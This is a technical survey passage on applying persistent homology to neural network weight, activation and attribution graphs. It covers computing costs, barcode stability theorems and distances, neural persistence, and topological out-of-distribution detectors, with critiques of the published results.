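Randomly initialised networks gave complexes similar in size to those from trained networks, and 3 of their 24 complexes also reached dimension four. For one architecture, 5 of the 12 untrained complexes were larger than the trained complex for the same quadrant. Bleher concludes that size and dimension do not show that a network learned the structure.

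The test also doesn't establish a group effect, because it checks whether suppressing several neurons together has an effect, but not whether that effect exceeds those of the individual neurons. It can also miss a real group effect if the neurons have no edges between them, as happened with a neuron that responded only when two others were both active.

### Computing costs

The amount of computation a flag complex requires depends more on the number of cliques than on the number of nodes. Lütgehetmann and colleagues wrote Flagser, a program for these complexes. On a laptop, it took 113 seconds to count the loops exactly in a complex with 4,656 nodes, 35,587 edges and about 1.5 million triangles. An approximate count took 39 seconds and was off by 65 out of 3,321 loops.

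A pruned attribution graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 edges would have about 400,000 triangles if its edges were placed at random, so computing its loops should be feasible. Higher dimensions can require much more time and memory. The computation for a network of jazz musicians with only 198 nodes and 2,742 edges took almost 11 hours and 76 gigabytes of memory. For a model of part of a rat's brain, with 31,300 nodes and 7.8 million edges, it took 12 hours even with approximation.

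An unpruned attribution graph can have millions of edges among far fewer nodes, which makes large cliques more likely. An analyst may therefore have to prune the graph before building its flag complex, and the result would again depend on a pruning level. The bare graph doesn't need pruning, since union-find can process all the edges.

Path homology is even harder to compute. In *Recursive Computation of Path Homology for Stratified Digraphs*, Zhu and Chi (2024) give the computational complexity of the general algorithm as O(n^(6+3p)) for n nodes and dimension p. Even for one-dimensional holes, doubling the number of nodes multiplies this bound by 512. Faster methods exist for that dimension, but Burfitt and colleagues report in *Inductive construction of path homology chains* (2024) that computation is not efficient in higher dimensions. Their paper comes with public software for small examples.

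Zhu and Chi's own algorithm is much faster for layered graphs, but it computes only holes whose dimension equals the length of the longest path. For 200 graphs with layers of 4, 10, 10 and 10 nodes and 90% of the possible edges, it took about 2 seconds, while the general algorithm took more than 3 hours. It also handles any acyclic graph by first discarding every edge that is not on a longest path. In the five-node example, this leaves only the chain from Dallas through Texas and "say a capital" to Austin, which has no holes. The algorithm gives the number of holes at each threshold, but not which ones persist from one threshold to the next.

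Huntsman's Euler characteristics take much less computation than full magnitude homology. The faster of the two programs for computing them uses ordinary decimal arithmetic and sometimes gives wrong answers for graphs with around a thousand nodes or more. The slower one uses whole-number polynomials, but it is exact only for numbers up to 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. That limit is too low for a fully connected graph with nine intermediate layers of 64 nodes each, whose Euler characteristic has an absolute value of 63⁹, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶.

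## What the stability theorems guarantee

The edge weights of an attribution graph are approximate because transcoders imitate the model imperfectly, and rewording a prompt shifts many weights slightly. If such small differences could greatly change a barcode, comparing two graphs by their barcodes would be uninformative. Stability theorems rule this out for graphs with the same nodes, but they guarantee much less when the nodes differ, as is usual between prompts.

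### Measuring the distance between barcodes

To compare two barcodes, we match bars in one to bars in the other, though some bars may stay unmatched. We give each matched pair a value equal to the larger of its differences in birth and death. An unmatched bar gets half its length, which is how far its ends must move to meet in the middle. We take the largest value in each possible matching, and the bottleneck distance is the smallest of these maximums.

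Suppose one barcode has two bars, from 0.90 to 0.50 and from 0.40 to 0.30, and a second barcode has one bar, from 0.85 to 0.43. In the best matching, the two long bars are paired. Their births differ by 0.05 and their deaths by 0.07, so the distance between them is the larger difference, 0.07. The short bar is unmatched and contributes half its length, 0.05. The bottleneck distance is the larger of these two values, 0.07.

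The Wasserstein distance adds up the costs c₁, c₂, … instead of taking the largest:

W_p = (c₁^p + c₂^p + …)^(1/p).

In the example, W₁ = 0.07 + 0.05 = 0.12 and W₂ = √(0.07² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.086. As p grows, W_p approaches the bottleneck distance.

Papers define the cost differently. Dłotko and Gurnari (2022), in *Euler Characteristic Curves and Profiles*, use the definition above. Skraba and Turner (2020), in *Wasserstein Stability for Persistence Diagrams*, add both shifts of each pair, which gives W₁ = 0.05 + 0.07 + 0.10 = 0.22 for the same barcodes. The two versions of W₁ differ by at most a factor of two.

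An infinite bar can only pair with another infinite bar, so all these distances are infinite when two barcodes have different numbers of infinite bars.

### The theorem for weighted graphs

Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved the basic result:

d_B(D(f), D(g)) ≤ max |f − g|.

Here f and g are two functions on the same space, D(f) and D(g) are their barcodes, and d_B is the bottleneck distance. The conditions are mild. The functions must be continuous, and the topology may change at only finitely many thresholds.

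For a weighted graph, the function assigns each node and edge the value at which it enters. If none of these values changes by more than ε, the barcode moves by at most ε. A bar longer than 2ε cannot disappear, because removing it would move the barcode by more than ε. When all the nodes enter at 1, only changes in the edge weights can move the barcode.

The original proof compares the graphs at shifted thresholds. Let G_t be the original graph at threshold t, and G′_t the graph with the changed weights. An edge with a weight of at least t before the change has a weight of at least t − ε after it, and the same holds in reverse, so

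G_t ⊆ G′_(t−ε) ⊆ G_(t−2ε).

A loop that survives in the original graph from t to t − 2ε must also exist in the changed graph at t − ε, since the changed graph at that threshold contains the original at t and is contained in the original at t − 2ε. The same argument works for components. This shows that every long bar has a counterpart nearby, but it doesn't show that the bars match one to one. Cohen-Steiner and colleagues prove the one-to-one matching by changing one function gradually into the other.

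Skraba and Turner give a simpler proof that suits graphs. It moves every weight in a straight line from its old value to its new one:

1. While the order of the edges stays the same, the union-find algorithm makes the same decisions. Each bar end is then the weight of one particular edge and moves exactly as far as that weight does.
2. When two edges swap places in the order, their weights are equal at that moment. The edges may exchange roles, but the barcode is the same either way.
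3. Each pair of edges swaps at most once, so there are finitely many stretches between swaps. The movements over all the stretches add up to at most ε.

In the five-node example with all nodes entering at 1.0, lowering the weight of the Texas–Austin edge from 0.6 to 0.55 moves one H0 death by 0.05 and leaves every other bar unchanged, so the barcode moves by exactly 0.05.

If the weight of the Texas edge falls from 0.6 to 0.25, it exchanges roles with the direct edge from Dallas to Austin, which has weight 0.3. The direct edge now joins the last two pieces, and the Texas edge closes a loop. The H0 deaths change from 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the loop appears at 0.25 instead of 0.3. The barcode moves by only 0.2, although the edge weight changed by 0.35.

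The guarantee also depends on when nodes enter. If each node enters with its first edge, its value is the weight of its strongest edge, which changes by at most ε if each edge weight does. If each node enters at its influence, which is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges, small changes can add up. For example, if 100 outgoing edges each gain 0.001, the node enters 0.1 earlier.

### What this says about pruning

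Dropping an edge is the same as setting its weight to zero. If we drop every edge with a weight below ε, no weight changes by more than ε, so the barcode should move by at most ε.

This fails for the bare graph described so far, because its loops never die. Deleting the edge of weight 0.2 between Texas and "say a capital" would remove an infinite bar, so the barcodes before and after would be infinitely far apart. Filling in everything at threshold zero fixes this, because every loop then dies at 0 and any pieces that are still separate merge there. Dłotko and Gurnari point out that a filtration ending in one solid simplex avoids the problem. In *Statistical topological data analysis using persistence landscapes* (2012), Bubenik suggests cutting off infinite bars at a fixed value, among other options.

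With the filtration closed off, the deleted loop has a bar from 0.2 to 0, and discarding that bar moves the barcode by only 0.1. If the graph stays connected after pruning, every deleted edge closed a loop, so the H0 bars do not move and the whole barcode moves by less than ε/2.

The same rule applies to the standard edge cut if the nodes and scores stay fixed, because the cut removes the edges with the lowest scores. In the directed version of the example, a cut at 90% removes the two edges scored 0.21 and 0.07. The other four still connect the graph, so the barcode moves by half of 0.21, or about 0.1. An analyst can get such a bound for any pruned graph from the highest score among the removed edges.

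The argument also covers removing nodes if each node enters at its influence. An edge's score never exceeds the influence of either node it connects, so removing every node with influence below a, along with its edges, changes no value by more than a. The barcode therefore moves by at most a. This again assumes that the remaining nodes and edges keep their scores from the full graph.

The theorem also limits how much a weak edge can change the flag complex's barcode by filling a loop. A triangle enters with its weakest edge, so if no edge weight changes by more than ε, neither does the triangle's value. In the diamond from a token to the logit, the loop's bar ran from 0.4 to 0.02 because a weak direct edge filled the loop. Without that edge, the bar runs from 0.4 to 0, a difference of 0.02. Stopping the filtration before the weak direct edges enter therefore moves the barcode by at most the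 threshold at which it stops.

### When many weights change at once

The bottleneck distance registers only the largest difference, so it cannot distinguish one shifted bar from a thousand. García-Redondo (2025), in *Topological Invariants for Data*, notes that practitioners often prefer Wasserstein distances for this reason. Their guarantee is weaker because small changes add up. Skraba and Turner prove that

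W_p ≤ (Σ |change in value|^p)^(1/p),

where the sum covers every node, edge and filled-in piece. Suppose all 20,000 edges of a pruned graph change by 0.001. The bottleneck distance is at most 0.001, but the bound is about 0.14 for W₂ and 20 for W₁.

Pruning with a 98% edge cut removes edges that hold about 2% of the total score. If the nodes and scores stay fixed, W₁ is therefore at most about 2% of that total, however many edges the cut removes.

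Flag complexes have a looser bound, since one edge can determine when many triangles enter. In a graph with 300 nodes, 20,000 edges and 400,000 triangles, an edge belongs to 60 triangles on average. If an edge is the weakest in all 60 of its triangles, changing its weight by δ could increase the bound on W₁ by as much as 61δ.

Skraba and Turner's theorem is recent, and they warn that researchers often misapply an older one. The older theorem covers Lipschitz functions, whose slope is bounded, on suitable spaces. On a curved surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent, it requires p to be at least the dimension of the space. Skraba and Turner say common mistakes include citing it for W₁ or W₂ on high-dimensional data and treating its bound as proportional to the change in the data.

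### Path homology and graphs of different sizes

Chowdhury and Mémoli prove a similar theorem for path homology. If two directed networks have the same nodes and no weight differs by more than ε, their barcodes are at most ε apart. Their weights are dissimilarities, so an edge of strength x gets the value 1 − x and strong edges enter first. An absent edge gets the value 1, so at that threshold every pair of nodes has edges in both directions, which fills every hole and ends the filtration.

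They applied the method to trade between 15 US industries from 1997 to 2015. They divided each of an industry's purchases by the industry's total, much as the pruning algorithm divides a feature's inputs, and computed a barcode for each year. The barcode for 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, differed clearly from the rest. Because the same 15 industries appeared every year, the theorem applied in its simple form.

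The theorem also covers networks of different sizes. A pairing matches every node of each network with at least one node of the other, and each pairing has a largest difference between corresponding weights. The distance between the barcodes is at most the smallest such difference over all pairings.

For two prompts whose attribution graphs have different numbers of nodes, however, this bound is useless. At least two nodes of the larger graph must be matched to the same node in the smaller one. A node's dissimilarity to itself is 0, so the match is close only if the two nodes have low dissimilarity in both directions. But an attribution graph has no cycles, so at least one direction has no edge and gets the value 1. The largest difference is therefore always 1, which is the most that any two weights between 0 and 1 can differ.

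### Landscapes, images and Betti curves

Statistical tests and classifiers usually need functions or vectors rather than lists of bars. Three common conversions have different guarantees.

| Summary | What it records | How to compare two of them | What limits the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence landscape | A tent over each bar, ranked by height at every threshold | Largest gap | Bottleneck distance |
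| Persistence landscape | As above | Area between them | W₁, if the weights have a fixed range |
| Persistence image | A smooth bump for each bar, summed on a grid | Total difference | W₁ |
| Betti curve | The number of bars at every threshold | Area between them | W₁ |
| Betti curve | As above | Largest gap | Neither distance |

Each tent in a landscape is half as high as its bar is long. The first landscape function follows the highest tent at every threshold, the second follows the next highest, and so on. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (2017) explains that a landscape keeps all the information in the barcode and says it has the same stability properties. Bubenik proves stability when the distance between two landscapes is measured as the largest gap between them.

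Skraba and Turner disprove it in general for the area between landscapes. Shortening a very long bar by a small amount r lowers its tent by r over a wide range, so the area can be arbitrarily large. This requires bars of unlimited length. If all weights lie between 0 and 1, as edge scores do, another of Bubenik's bounds implies that the area is at most 2W₁. Raw weights have no such limit, which is another reason to prefer scores.

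Landscapes are easy to average, so an analyst can use them to compare groups of prompts. Bubenik tested this on ten noisy samples of points from a torus and ten from a sphere. The H0 landscapes differed significantly (p = 0.011), although both shapes have one component. The average landscapes looked alike but were slightly shifted, so the test detected a difference in geometry rather than topology. A significant difference between two groups of attribution graphs could likewise reflect a general shift in their weights.

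The stability guarantee for persistence images uses W₁ because the images add up contributions from all the bars. If a diagram consists of k copies of the same bar, the image's pixel values are k times as large as for one copy, but the diagram's W_p distance from the empty diagram is only k^(1/p) times as large. Skraba and Turner use this to show that, for any p above 1, no constant multiple of W_p can bound the change in an additive summary. Many small changes to the bars can therefore alter an image considerably while the bottleneck distance stays small.

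Published claims about Betti curves appear to conflict. In *Instability of the Betti Sequence for Persistent Homology*, Johnson and Jung (2021) divide the range of thresholds into intervals and count the bars present in each. If the end of a bar crosses from one interval into the next, one count changes by 1, however small the movement, so no multiple of W₁ or the bottleneck distance can bound the change. Dłotko and Gurnari prove that the area between two Betti curves is at most 2W₁ and present this as contradicting earlier claims of instability.

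Both results are correct, because one concerns the height of the difference between the curves and the other its area. When the Texas–Austin edge falls from 0.6 to 0.55, the number of components differs by 1, but only between those two thresholds, so the area is 0.05. An analyst who sampled the curves only at 0.58 would still see a full extra component. Comparing whole curves by area is safer, as is using Johnson and Jung's smoothed version, which replaces the counts with Gaussian weights. They leave open how wide the Gaussians should be.

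Dłotko and Gurnari's guarantee extends to the Euler characteristic curve, which for a graph is the number of components minus the number of loops. The curve is therefore stable, but on a bare graph it equals the number of nodes minus the number of edges, so it does not depend on how the edges connect the nodes.

### Changes that the theorems do not cover

The theorems take the filtration values as given, but small changes in the model can change those values a lot. Suppose a feature receives 0.01 from each of two sources. If one contribution rises to 0.02, that source's share of the input rises from 0.50 to 0.67, an increase about 17 times as large as the increase in the raw weight. The risk is greatest for features with little total input. Edge scores reduce this risk because they multiply the share by the feature's influence.

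Small relative errors in the raw weights are safer. If every weight changes by at most 1%, each share changes by at most about 2%. A path's contribution is the product of the shares along it, so the contribution of a ten-edge path can grow by up to 22%. A node's influence is the sum of the contributions of its paths to the output, so it can also grow by up to 22% if none of those paths has more than ten edges.

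In *Topological Uncertainty*, Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021) compute H0 barcodes for each layer of a network, weighting each connection by the size of the neuron's activation times the connection's weight. When the input changes, the barcodes change by at most a constant times the change in the input, where the constant depends on the network's architecture and weights. Their graphs have the same neurons for every input, whereas in an attribution graph a small change in the input can activate a feature and so add a node.

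Adding one node can move the barcode a long way. Suppose all nodes enter at 1.0, and a new feature joins the five-node example through one edge of weight 0.02. The feature adds an H0 bar from 1.0 to 0.02. The optimal matching pairs this bar with the old one that ended at 0.5, so the barcode moves by 0.48, although the feature barely affects anything. The most that finite bars between 0 and 1 can move the barcode is 0.5. If nodes enter at their influence and the other scores stay the same, the barcode moves by at most the new node's influence.

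Using a different transcoder can replace the whole set of nodes. In the earlier example with three identical Texas features, if nodes enter at their influence, the only finite H0 bar ends at 0.21 instead of 0.43. The barcode moves by about 0.21 while the model's computation stays the same. None of the theorems gives a useful bound on this effect, so an analyst would have to measure it by building graphs for the same prompt with several transcoders.

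Pruning by influence can also differ from dropping weak edges. A node cut may remove two features joined by a strong edge because neither affects the answer. If the barcode uses raw weights and that edge has weight 0.9, the theorem allows the barcode to move by up to 0.9. If the barcode uses edge scores, recalculating them after the cut can also move it. *Stabilizing the unstable output of persistent homology computations* (Bendich, Bubenik and Wagner, 2015) describes a similar problem with point clouds, where removing points in sparse regions can make the barcode unstable.

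The link between a bar and the piece of the graph that creates it is unstable. Suppose Dallas and Texas are already connected, and the edges from Texas and Dallas to "Austin" have weights of 0.301 and 0.300. The Texas edge joins Austin to the pair, and the Dallas edge closes a loop. Lowering the Texas edge by 0.002 swaps these roles but barely changes the barcode. An analyst who explained the output by the edge that caused the merger would then switch from the indirect route through Texas to the direct route from Dallas. Bendich and colleagues propose perturbing the input many times and averaging the results.

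### Stability, sensitivity and importance

Stability alone does not show that a barcode can tell two computations apart, since a method that gave every graph the same barcode would be perfectly stable. *Interleaving Distance between Merge Trees*, by Morozov, Beketayev and Weber, shows that the H0 barcode loses distinctions that a stable summary can keep. A merge tree records which components join and at what threshold, much like the dendrograms used in brain research. The paper proves that merge trees are also stable, and that the distance between two of them is never smaller than the bottleneck distance between their barcodes. Merge trees can also separate some graphs that have the same barcode.

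A long bar also doesn't show that part of a graph matters to the model. Cohen-Steiner and colleagues argue that the importance of a topological feature can be measured by how much the function must change to remove it. In an attribution graph, that function is the set of numbers attached to nodes and edges. Suppose two of the model's features share an edge with a raw weight of 0.9 but connect to the rest of the graph only at 0.02. If all nodes enter at 1.0, the pair has a bar of length 0.98, and removing that bar would require a large change in the weights. Yet switching off both features might leave the model's answer unchanged, which only an intervention on the model itself can test.

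## Results on the weights and activations of smaller networks

Researchers computed barcodes for small image classifiers several years before attribution graphs existed. Ballester and colleagues count work on neurons, their weights and their activations as the largest branch of topological research on neural networks. Some of this work multiplies an activation by a weight to get each edge's value, as attribution graphs do. Several early results looked promising, but researchers later matched some of them using simpler statistics.

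### Neural persistence

Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, treat each fully connected layer as a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose edges are the network's weights. They take absolute values, divide by the largest weight in the network, and add edges from strongest to weakest, with all neurons present at 1. They use only H0, so the bars end at the weights w of the layer's maximum spanning tree. The neural persistence of the layer is

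NP = (Σ (1 − w)^p)^(1/p),

where the sum covers the tree edges and p is normally 2. To compare layers of different sizes, they divide by the largest possible value, which is √(V − 1) for V neurons when p = 2 and the weights range from 0 to 1. They then average over the layers.

Suppose a layer has three inputs and three outputs, with four strong weights of 1 and five weak weights of 0. If the strong weights connect two inputs to two outputs, they form a loop, so the tree can include only three of them and needs two weak ones. Then NP = √2, or 0.63 after dividing by √5. If the strong weights form no loop, the tree includes all four and one weak one, so NP = 1, or 0.45 after dividing. The measure is therefore higher when strong weights are concentrated on a few neurons. It is also higher when most weights are small compared with the largest.

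Rieck and colleagues trained single-layer networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The measure's values for the trained networks differed clearly from those for random matrices and for networks whose training had failed. Two established training methods raised the measure in networks with two hidden layers of 650 neurons. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised it more than batch normalisation, which rescales activations.

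The measure's main practical use was early stopping. Training for too long can make a network memorise its training data, so engineers usually set aside validation data and stop when the error on them no longer falls. Rieck and colleagues stop when neural persistence no longer rises, which requires no validation data. They compared the two rules on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, under 625 combinations of settings. On average, their rule stopped 0.53 epochs earlier (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and lost 0.08 percentage points of accuracy. It also worked better when many of the labels were wrong, in which case the validation rule stopped late or not at all.

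The rule was less reliable elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, some settings led to up to 15 extra epochs out of 80. With convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image, stopping early lowered accuracy by up to 4 percentage points and never improved it.

High neural persistence also didn't mean high accuracy. Rieck and colleagues gave some networks starting weights with a neural persistence of about 0.90 instead of the usual 0.38. Among those whose neural persistence ended between 0.90 and 0.95, accuracy ranged from about 10%, which is chance for ten classes, to 86%. When neural persistence stops rising, training may have settled, but this doesn't show how much the network has learned.

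### How much the variance of the weights explains

Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, asked what neural persistence adds to simple properties of the weights. They trained 1,440 networks with two to four layers and 60 linear classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST, which includes handwritten letters. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which keeps the values of the weights, and therefore their variance, but destroys their arrangement.

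Shuffling changed neural persistence considerably in the linear classifiers. In the deeper networks, it made a significant difference in 60 of 72 tests on the first layer and in none of 144 tests on later layers. A paired test would have been more sensitive, because each shuffled matrix came from one of the networks in the comparison. But the changes in later layers were mostly below 0.02, about as large as the differences between networks with different random starts, so any arrangement that the measure could detect in those layers had only a small effect.

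For linear classifiers trained on the same dataset, the logarithm of the weights' variance explained about 99% of the variation in neural persistence. The relationship was also roughly linear in deeper networks. This makes sense because the spanning tree consists mostly of each neuron's strongest connection. Unless the weights are arranged in a special way, the strength of those connections depends on the distribution of the weights and the size of the layer. Girrbach and colleagues also found that dividing neural persistence by its maximum doesn't remove the effect of layer size. With weights from a fixed distribution, the normalised value falls as the layer grows, for the same reason that larger random graphs seem more tightly connected.

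Variance also worked about as well as neural persistence in practice. When it was used as a stopping rule, training ran two epochs longer on average and accuracy was slightly higher. It was about as good at distinguishing networks trained with dropout or batch normalisation. Rieck and colleagues had tried a simple alternative, a norm of all the weights, but it never triggered the stopping rule. They took this to mean that neural persistence captures information hidden among the weights. The success of variance suggests instead that they had picked a poor alternative.

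Girrbach and colleagues propose a replacement, deep graph persistence, with two changes. First, they subtract each layer's mean weight and divide by its standard deviation. Second, they replace the separate layers with one graph that connects the network's inputs directly to its outputs. The edge from input a to output b has the value

S(a, b) = the largest value, over all paths from a to b, of the weakest edge on the path.

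In the five-node attribution graph with raw weights, the weakest edges on the three routes from Dallas to Austin have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, so S is 0.6. Influence would add the contributions of all three routes, whereas S depends only on the best one.

The new measure no longer tracked the variance of the weights, but it was no better for early stopping. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that it is still difficult to tell from a network's weights, without any data, whether it will generalise or has even finished training.

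### Activation graphs and adversarial inputs

An activation graph includes the data by giving each input its own edge weights. Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, define the weight of the edge from neuron u to neuron v in the next layer as

|w(u→v) · h(u)|,

where h(u) is the activation of u. An attribution graph's raw edge weight has the same form, but there w sums every linear route between two features. Here it is a single entry in a weight matrix.

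Gebhart and colleagues build one graph for the whole network, in which each neuron enters with its first edge. They compute H0 and keep the edges that form each component. They compare two inputs by checking which of these edges both share, giving more weight to strong edges and long-lived components. They train a support vector machine to predict an image's class from these comparisons.

They also tested the classifier on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. The network's own accuracy on these images was 0%.

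| Dataset | Activation function | Network, original images | Subgraph classifier, original images | Subgraph classifier, adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU | 97.6% | 89.3% | 70.3% |
| MNIST | Sigmoid | 88.8% | 89.1% | 83.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ReLU | 90.0% | 89.3% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Sigmoid | 80.2% | 80.0% | 73.3% |

The subgraphs therefore usually still contained enough information to identify the true class. Gebhart and colleagues argue that adversarial changes disrupt the structure that the original image activates, rather than activate the structure of the wrong class. As evidence, they report that the edges an attack added did not match the subgraphs of the class it targeted.

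The recovery scores are weak evidence about the network, however. The first layer's edges multiply pixel values by weights, so the subgraphs contain much of the image itself. An adversarial change leaves most of the image intact, so a classifier trained directly on the pixels might also recover the true class. Gebhart and colleagues compare their classifier only with the network. Huntsman's digit-shaped images raised a similar doubt. Repeating the test without the first layer would help show what later layers retain.

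### Topological Uncertainty

Lacombe and colleagues use the same edge weights but build a separate graph for each layer. Each layer has the same neurons for every input, so its spanning tree always has the same number of edges, N. They sort the tree weights and average them, position by position, over the training inputs that the network assigns to each class. For a new input, the distance in one layer is

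D = √((1/N) Σ (wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)²),

where w̄ᵢ is the average weight at position i for the predicted class. If the tree weights are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the averages are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, D is about 0.13. Topological Uncertainty is the average of D over the layers, and a high value suggests that the input activates the network in an unusual way.

Lacombe and colleagues used it to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. The baseline used the network's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen class, and treated low confidence as the warning sign. The table shows results for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The score, AUC, is the chance that a detector ranks an out-of-distribution input as more suspicious than a familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. The last column is 100 minus the baseline, which is the score the baseline would get if high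 confidence were the warning sign.

| Out-of-distribution images | Topological Uncertainty | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.4 | 54.9 | 45.1 |
| MNIST | 94.7 | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 65.8 | 27.6 | 72.4 |
| Textures (DTD) | 57.3 | 32.6 | 67.4 |
| Uniform noise | 80.2 | 31.8 | 68.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.2 | 27.2 | 72.8 |

Topological Uncertainty beat the confidence baseline on all six sets. But on four of them the baseline did worse than guessing, because the network was more confident about strange inputs than familiar ones. Treating high confidence as the sign of a strange input would have beaten Topological Uncertainty on house numbers and textures. The baseline also did worse than guessing on two datasets of molecules, where it scored 1.1 to 31 and Topological Uncertainty scored 99.8 to 100. Reversing the rule would raise three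 of those four baseline scores above 98. But nobody would know in advance which way to read the confidence, and Topological Uncertainty doesn't have this problem.

Lacombe and colleagues also tested their uncertainty measure as a way to choose a network. They trained 45 networks, each to distinguish one pair of MNIST digits, and gave them unlabelled images of a pair. The five networks with the lowest uncertainty were on average 14.8 percentage points more accurate than the five with the highest. Choosing by confidence gave a difference of 6.6 points. On Fashion-MNIST, the differences were 12.6 and 4.7 points.

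In a third test, they flipped up to 500 pixels in each MNIST image. As they flipped more pixels, accuracy fell and Topological Uncertainty rose, while confidence stayed close to 100%.

These results don't show that the arrangement of the connections matters. If a strange input doubled every activation, every tree weight would double and the score would change, even though the tree would have the same edges. A detector that measured only the total activation in each layer might flag the same inputs.

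### Comparison with other detectors

Girrbach and colleagues compared Topological Uncertainty with three stronger alternatives. The first was *MAGDiff* (2023), which compares an input's activation graph with the average graph for each class, without a topological summary. The second used the network's full list of class probabilities. The third was their own deep graph persistence, with each edge's value calculated by multiplying activation by weight.

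The task was to detect whether a batch of images had been corrupted, by comparing it with a clean batch. The table gives the percentage of corrupted batches that each method detected, for batches of 100 images and two of the four types of corruption.

| Dataset | Corruption | Class probabilities | Topological Uncertainty | *MAGDiff* | Deep graph persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 18.9 | 31.3 | 38.5 | 50.9 |
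| CIFAR-10 | Blacked-out pixels | 36.6 | 58.8 | 50.5 | 79.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian noise | 43.1 | 16.1 | 32.8 | 40.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Blacked-out pixels | 35.4 | 43.5 | 42.7 | 54.4 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 65.0 | 37.2 | 51.3 | 79.2 |
| MNIST | Blacked-out pixels | 66.8 | 62.3 | 66.0 | 58.1 |

Across four types of corruption and three datasets, Topological Uncertainty beat the class probabilities in only 5 of 12 cases at this batch size. *MAGDiff* beat Topological Uncertainty in 9 of them, so reducing each layer to its spanning tree usually lost useful information. Deep graph persistence was the best method in 8 of the 12, but it was worse than the baselines at detecting subtler changes such as rotation and zoom, which Girrbach and colleagues left out of their main comparison.

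Much of its advantage came from rescaling the layers. On MNIST with Gaussian noise, adding only the rescaling to Topological Uncertainty raised the detection rate from 37% to 75%. Connecting inputs to outputs without the rescaling gave 68%, and both changes together gave 79%.

### Uncertainty about the weights

Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend the idea to Bayesian neural networks. Training such a network produces a probability distribution over its weights, from which one can draw many versions of the network. For each input, Yeh and Yang draw 30 versions and compute the H0 barcode of every layer. Their score, predictive topological uncertainty, is the variance of the barcodes across the versions, averaged over the layers. The earlier score instead measures how far the input is from the training data.

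To test whole datasets rather than single inputs, they compute the score for every input in two datasets and measure the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores. They then run a permutation test, repeatedly shuffling the scores between the two sets to find how often chance alone gives a distance at least as large.

The experiments used small networks trained on SVHN, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, with all images converted to greyscale at 28 × 28 pixels. In all nine comparisons with a different dataset, including CIFAR-10, the p-value was 0.026 or lower. In the three comparisons with the same dataset, it was 0.976, 0.946 and 0.053, so the last was close to a false alarm. Yeh and Yang describe the comparison of SVHN with CIFAR-10 as a failure, although its listed p-value, 0.026, is below their cut-off of 0.05.

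These distinctions are easy because digits, clothes and photographs look very different, and Yeh and Yang give no scores for other detectors on the same task. They also prove a stability theorem, which guarantees that similar input distributions give similar score distributions.

They use only H0 because they claim that a bipartite graph, whose edges all run between two groups of nodes, cannot contain a cycle. This is wrong because two inputs that both feed the same two outputs form a cycle of four edges. The method ignores all such cycles.

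### Functional connectomes

Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025), in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, use a type of graph from brain research. The nodes are hidden neurons, and an edge's weight is the absolute correlation between two neurons' activations over a set of inputs. Every pair of neurons gets an edge, and two neurons can be highly correlated without being directly connected. Earlier work on such graphs removed edges below a fixed threshold. This paper avoids the threshold by using the complete barcode of the bare graph, in which the tree weights describe components and the remaining weights describe loops.

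To compare two networks, they sort both lists of weights, pair the weights in order and add up the squared differences. This takes about a second for graphs with thousands of nodes and millions of edges. The standard methods they tested, which fill in triangles, could handle dense graphs with only a few hundred nodes.

In the first of two experiments, they trained 80 networks on each of three datasets. A quarter of the networks used batch normalisation, a quarter used dropout, a quarter used a penalty on large weights, and a quarter used none of these. They then grouped the graphs into four clusters without using the labels. Purity is the share of graphs that belong to the most common type in their cluster.

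| Dataset | Sorted barcode | Best method with filled triangles | Edge-by-edge comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The average accuracy was the same for all four types of network on each dataset, so the barcodes detected a difference that accuracy did not show. Edge-by-edge comparison probably did badly because neurons in separately trained networks don't correspond, so the fifth neuron in one network may do the same job as the ninetieth in another. Barcodes have no node labels, which was a disadvantage in the 2012 brain study but is an advantage here.

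In the second experiment, each graph showed how one network processed one class of images, and the aim was to recover the ten classes by clustering the graphs. The sorted barcode had a purity of 0.46 to 0.57, clearly better than chance, and was the best method in 4 of 12 cases. Songdechakraiwut and Wu put chance at 0.1, but it would be roughly 0.2 for ten random clusters of 20 graphs, because purity counts whichever class happens to be most common in each cluster.

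The differences they detected may not be topological, though. Batch normalisation, for example, might simply make neurons more or less correlated overall. The MNIST networks have 192 hidden neurons, so about 99% of their 18,336 correlations are in the list of loops. The distance between two barcodes is therefore probably close to the distance between two sorted lists of all the correlations. Sorted lists, like barcodes, need no node labels, so they would make a better control than edge-by-edge comparison, but they were not among the six baselines.

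### How attribution graphs differ

Some of these methods would need changes to work on attribution graphs. Topological Uncertainty subtracts tree weights position by position, but two prompts usually activate different numbers of features, so their lists of tree weights have different lengths. A distance that allows unmatched bars would solve this, but it would then partly reflect the number of features.

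The layer-by-layer approach also suits these networks better than it suits transformers, because it would miss every layer-skipping edge in an attribution graph. Gebhart and colleagues' single graph for the whole network is closer to an attribution graph, but it also lacks these edges.

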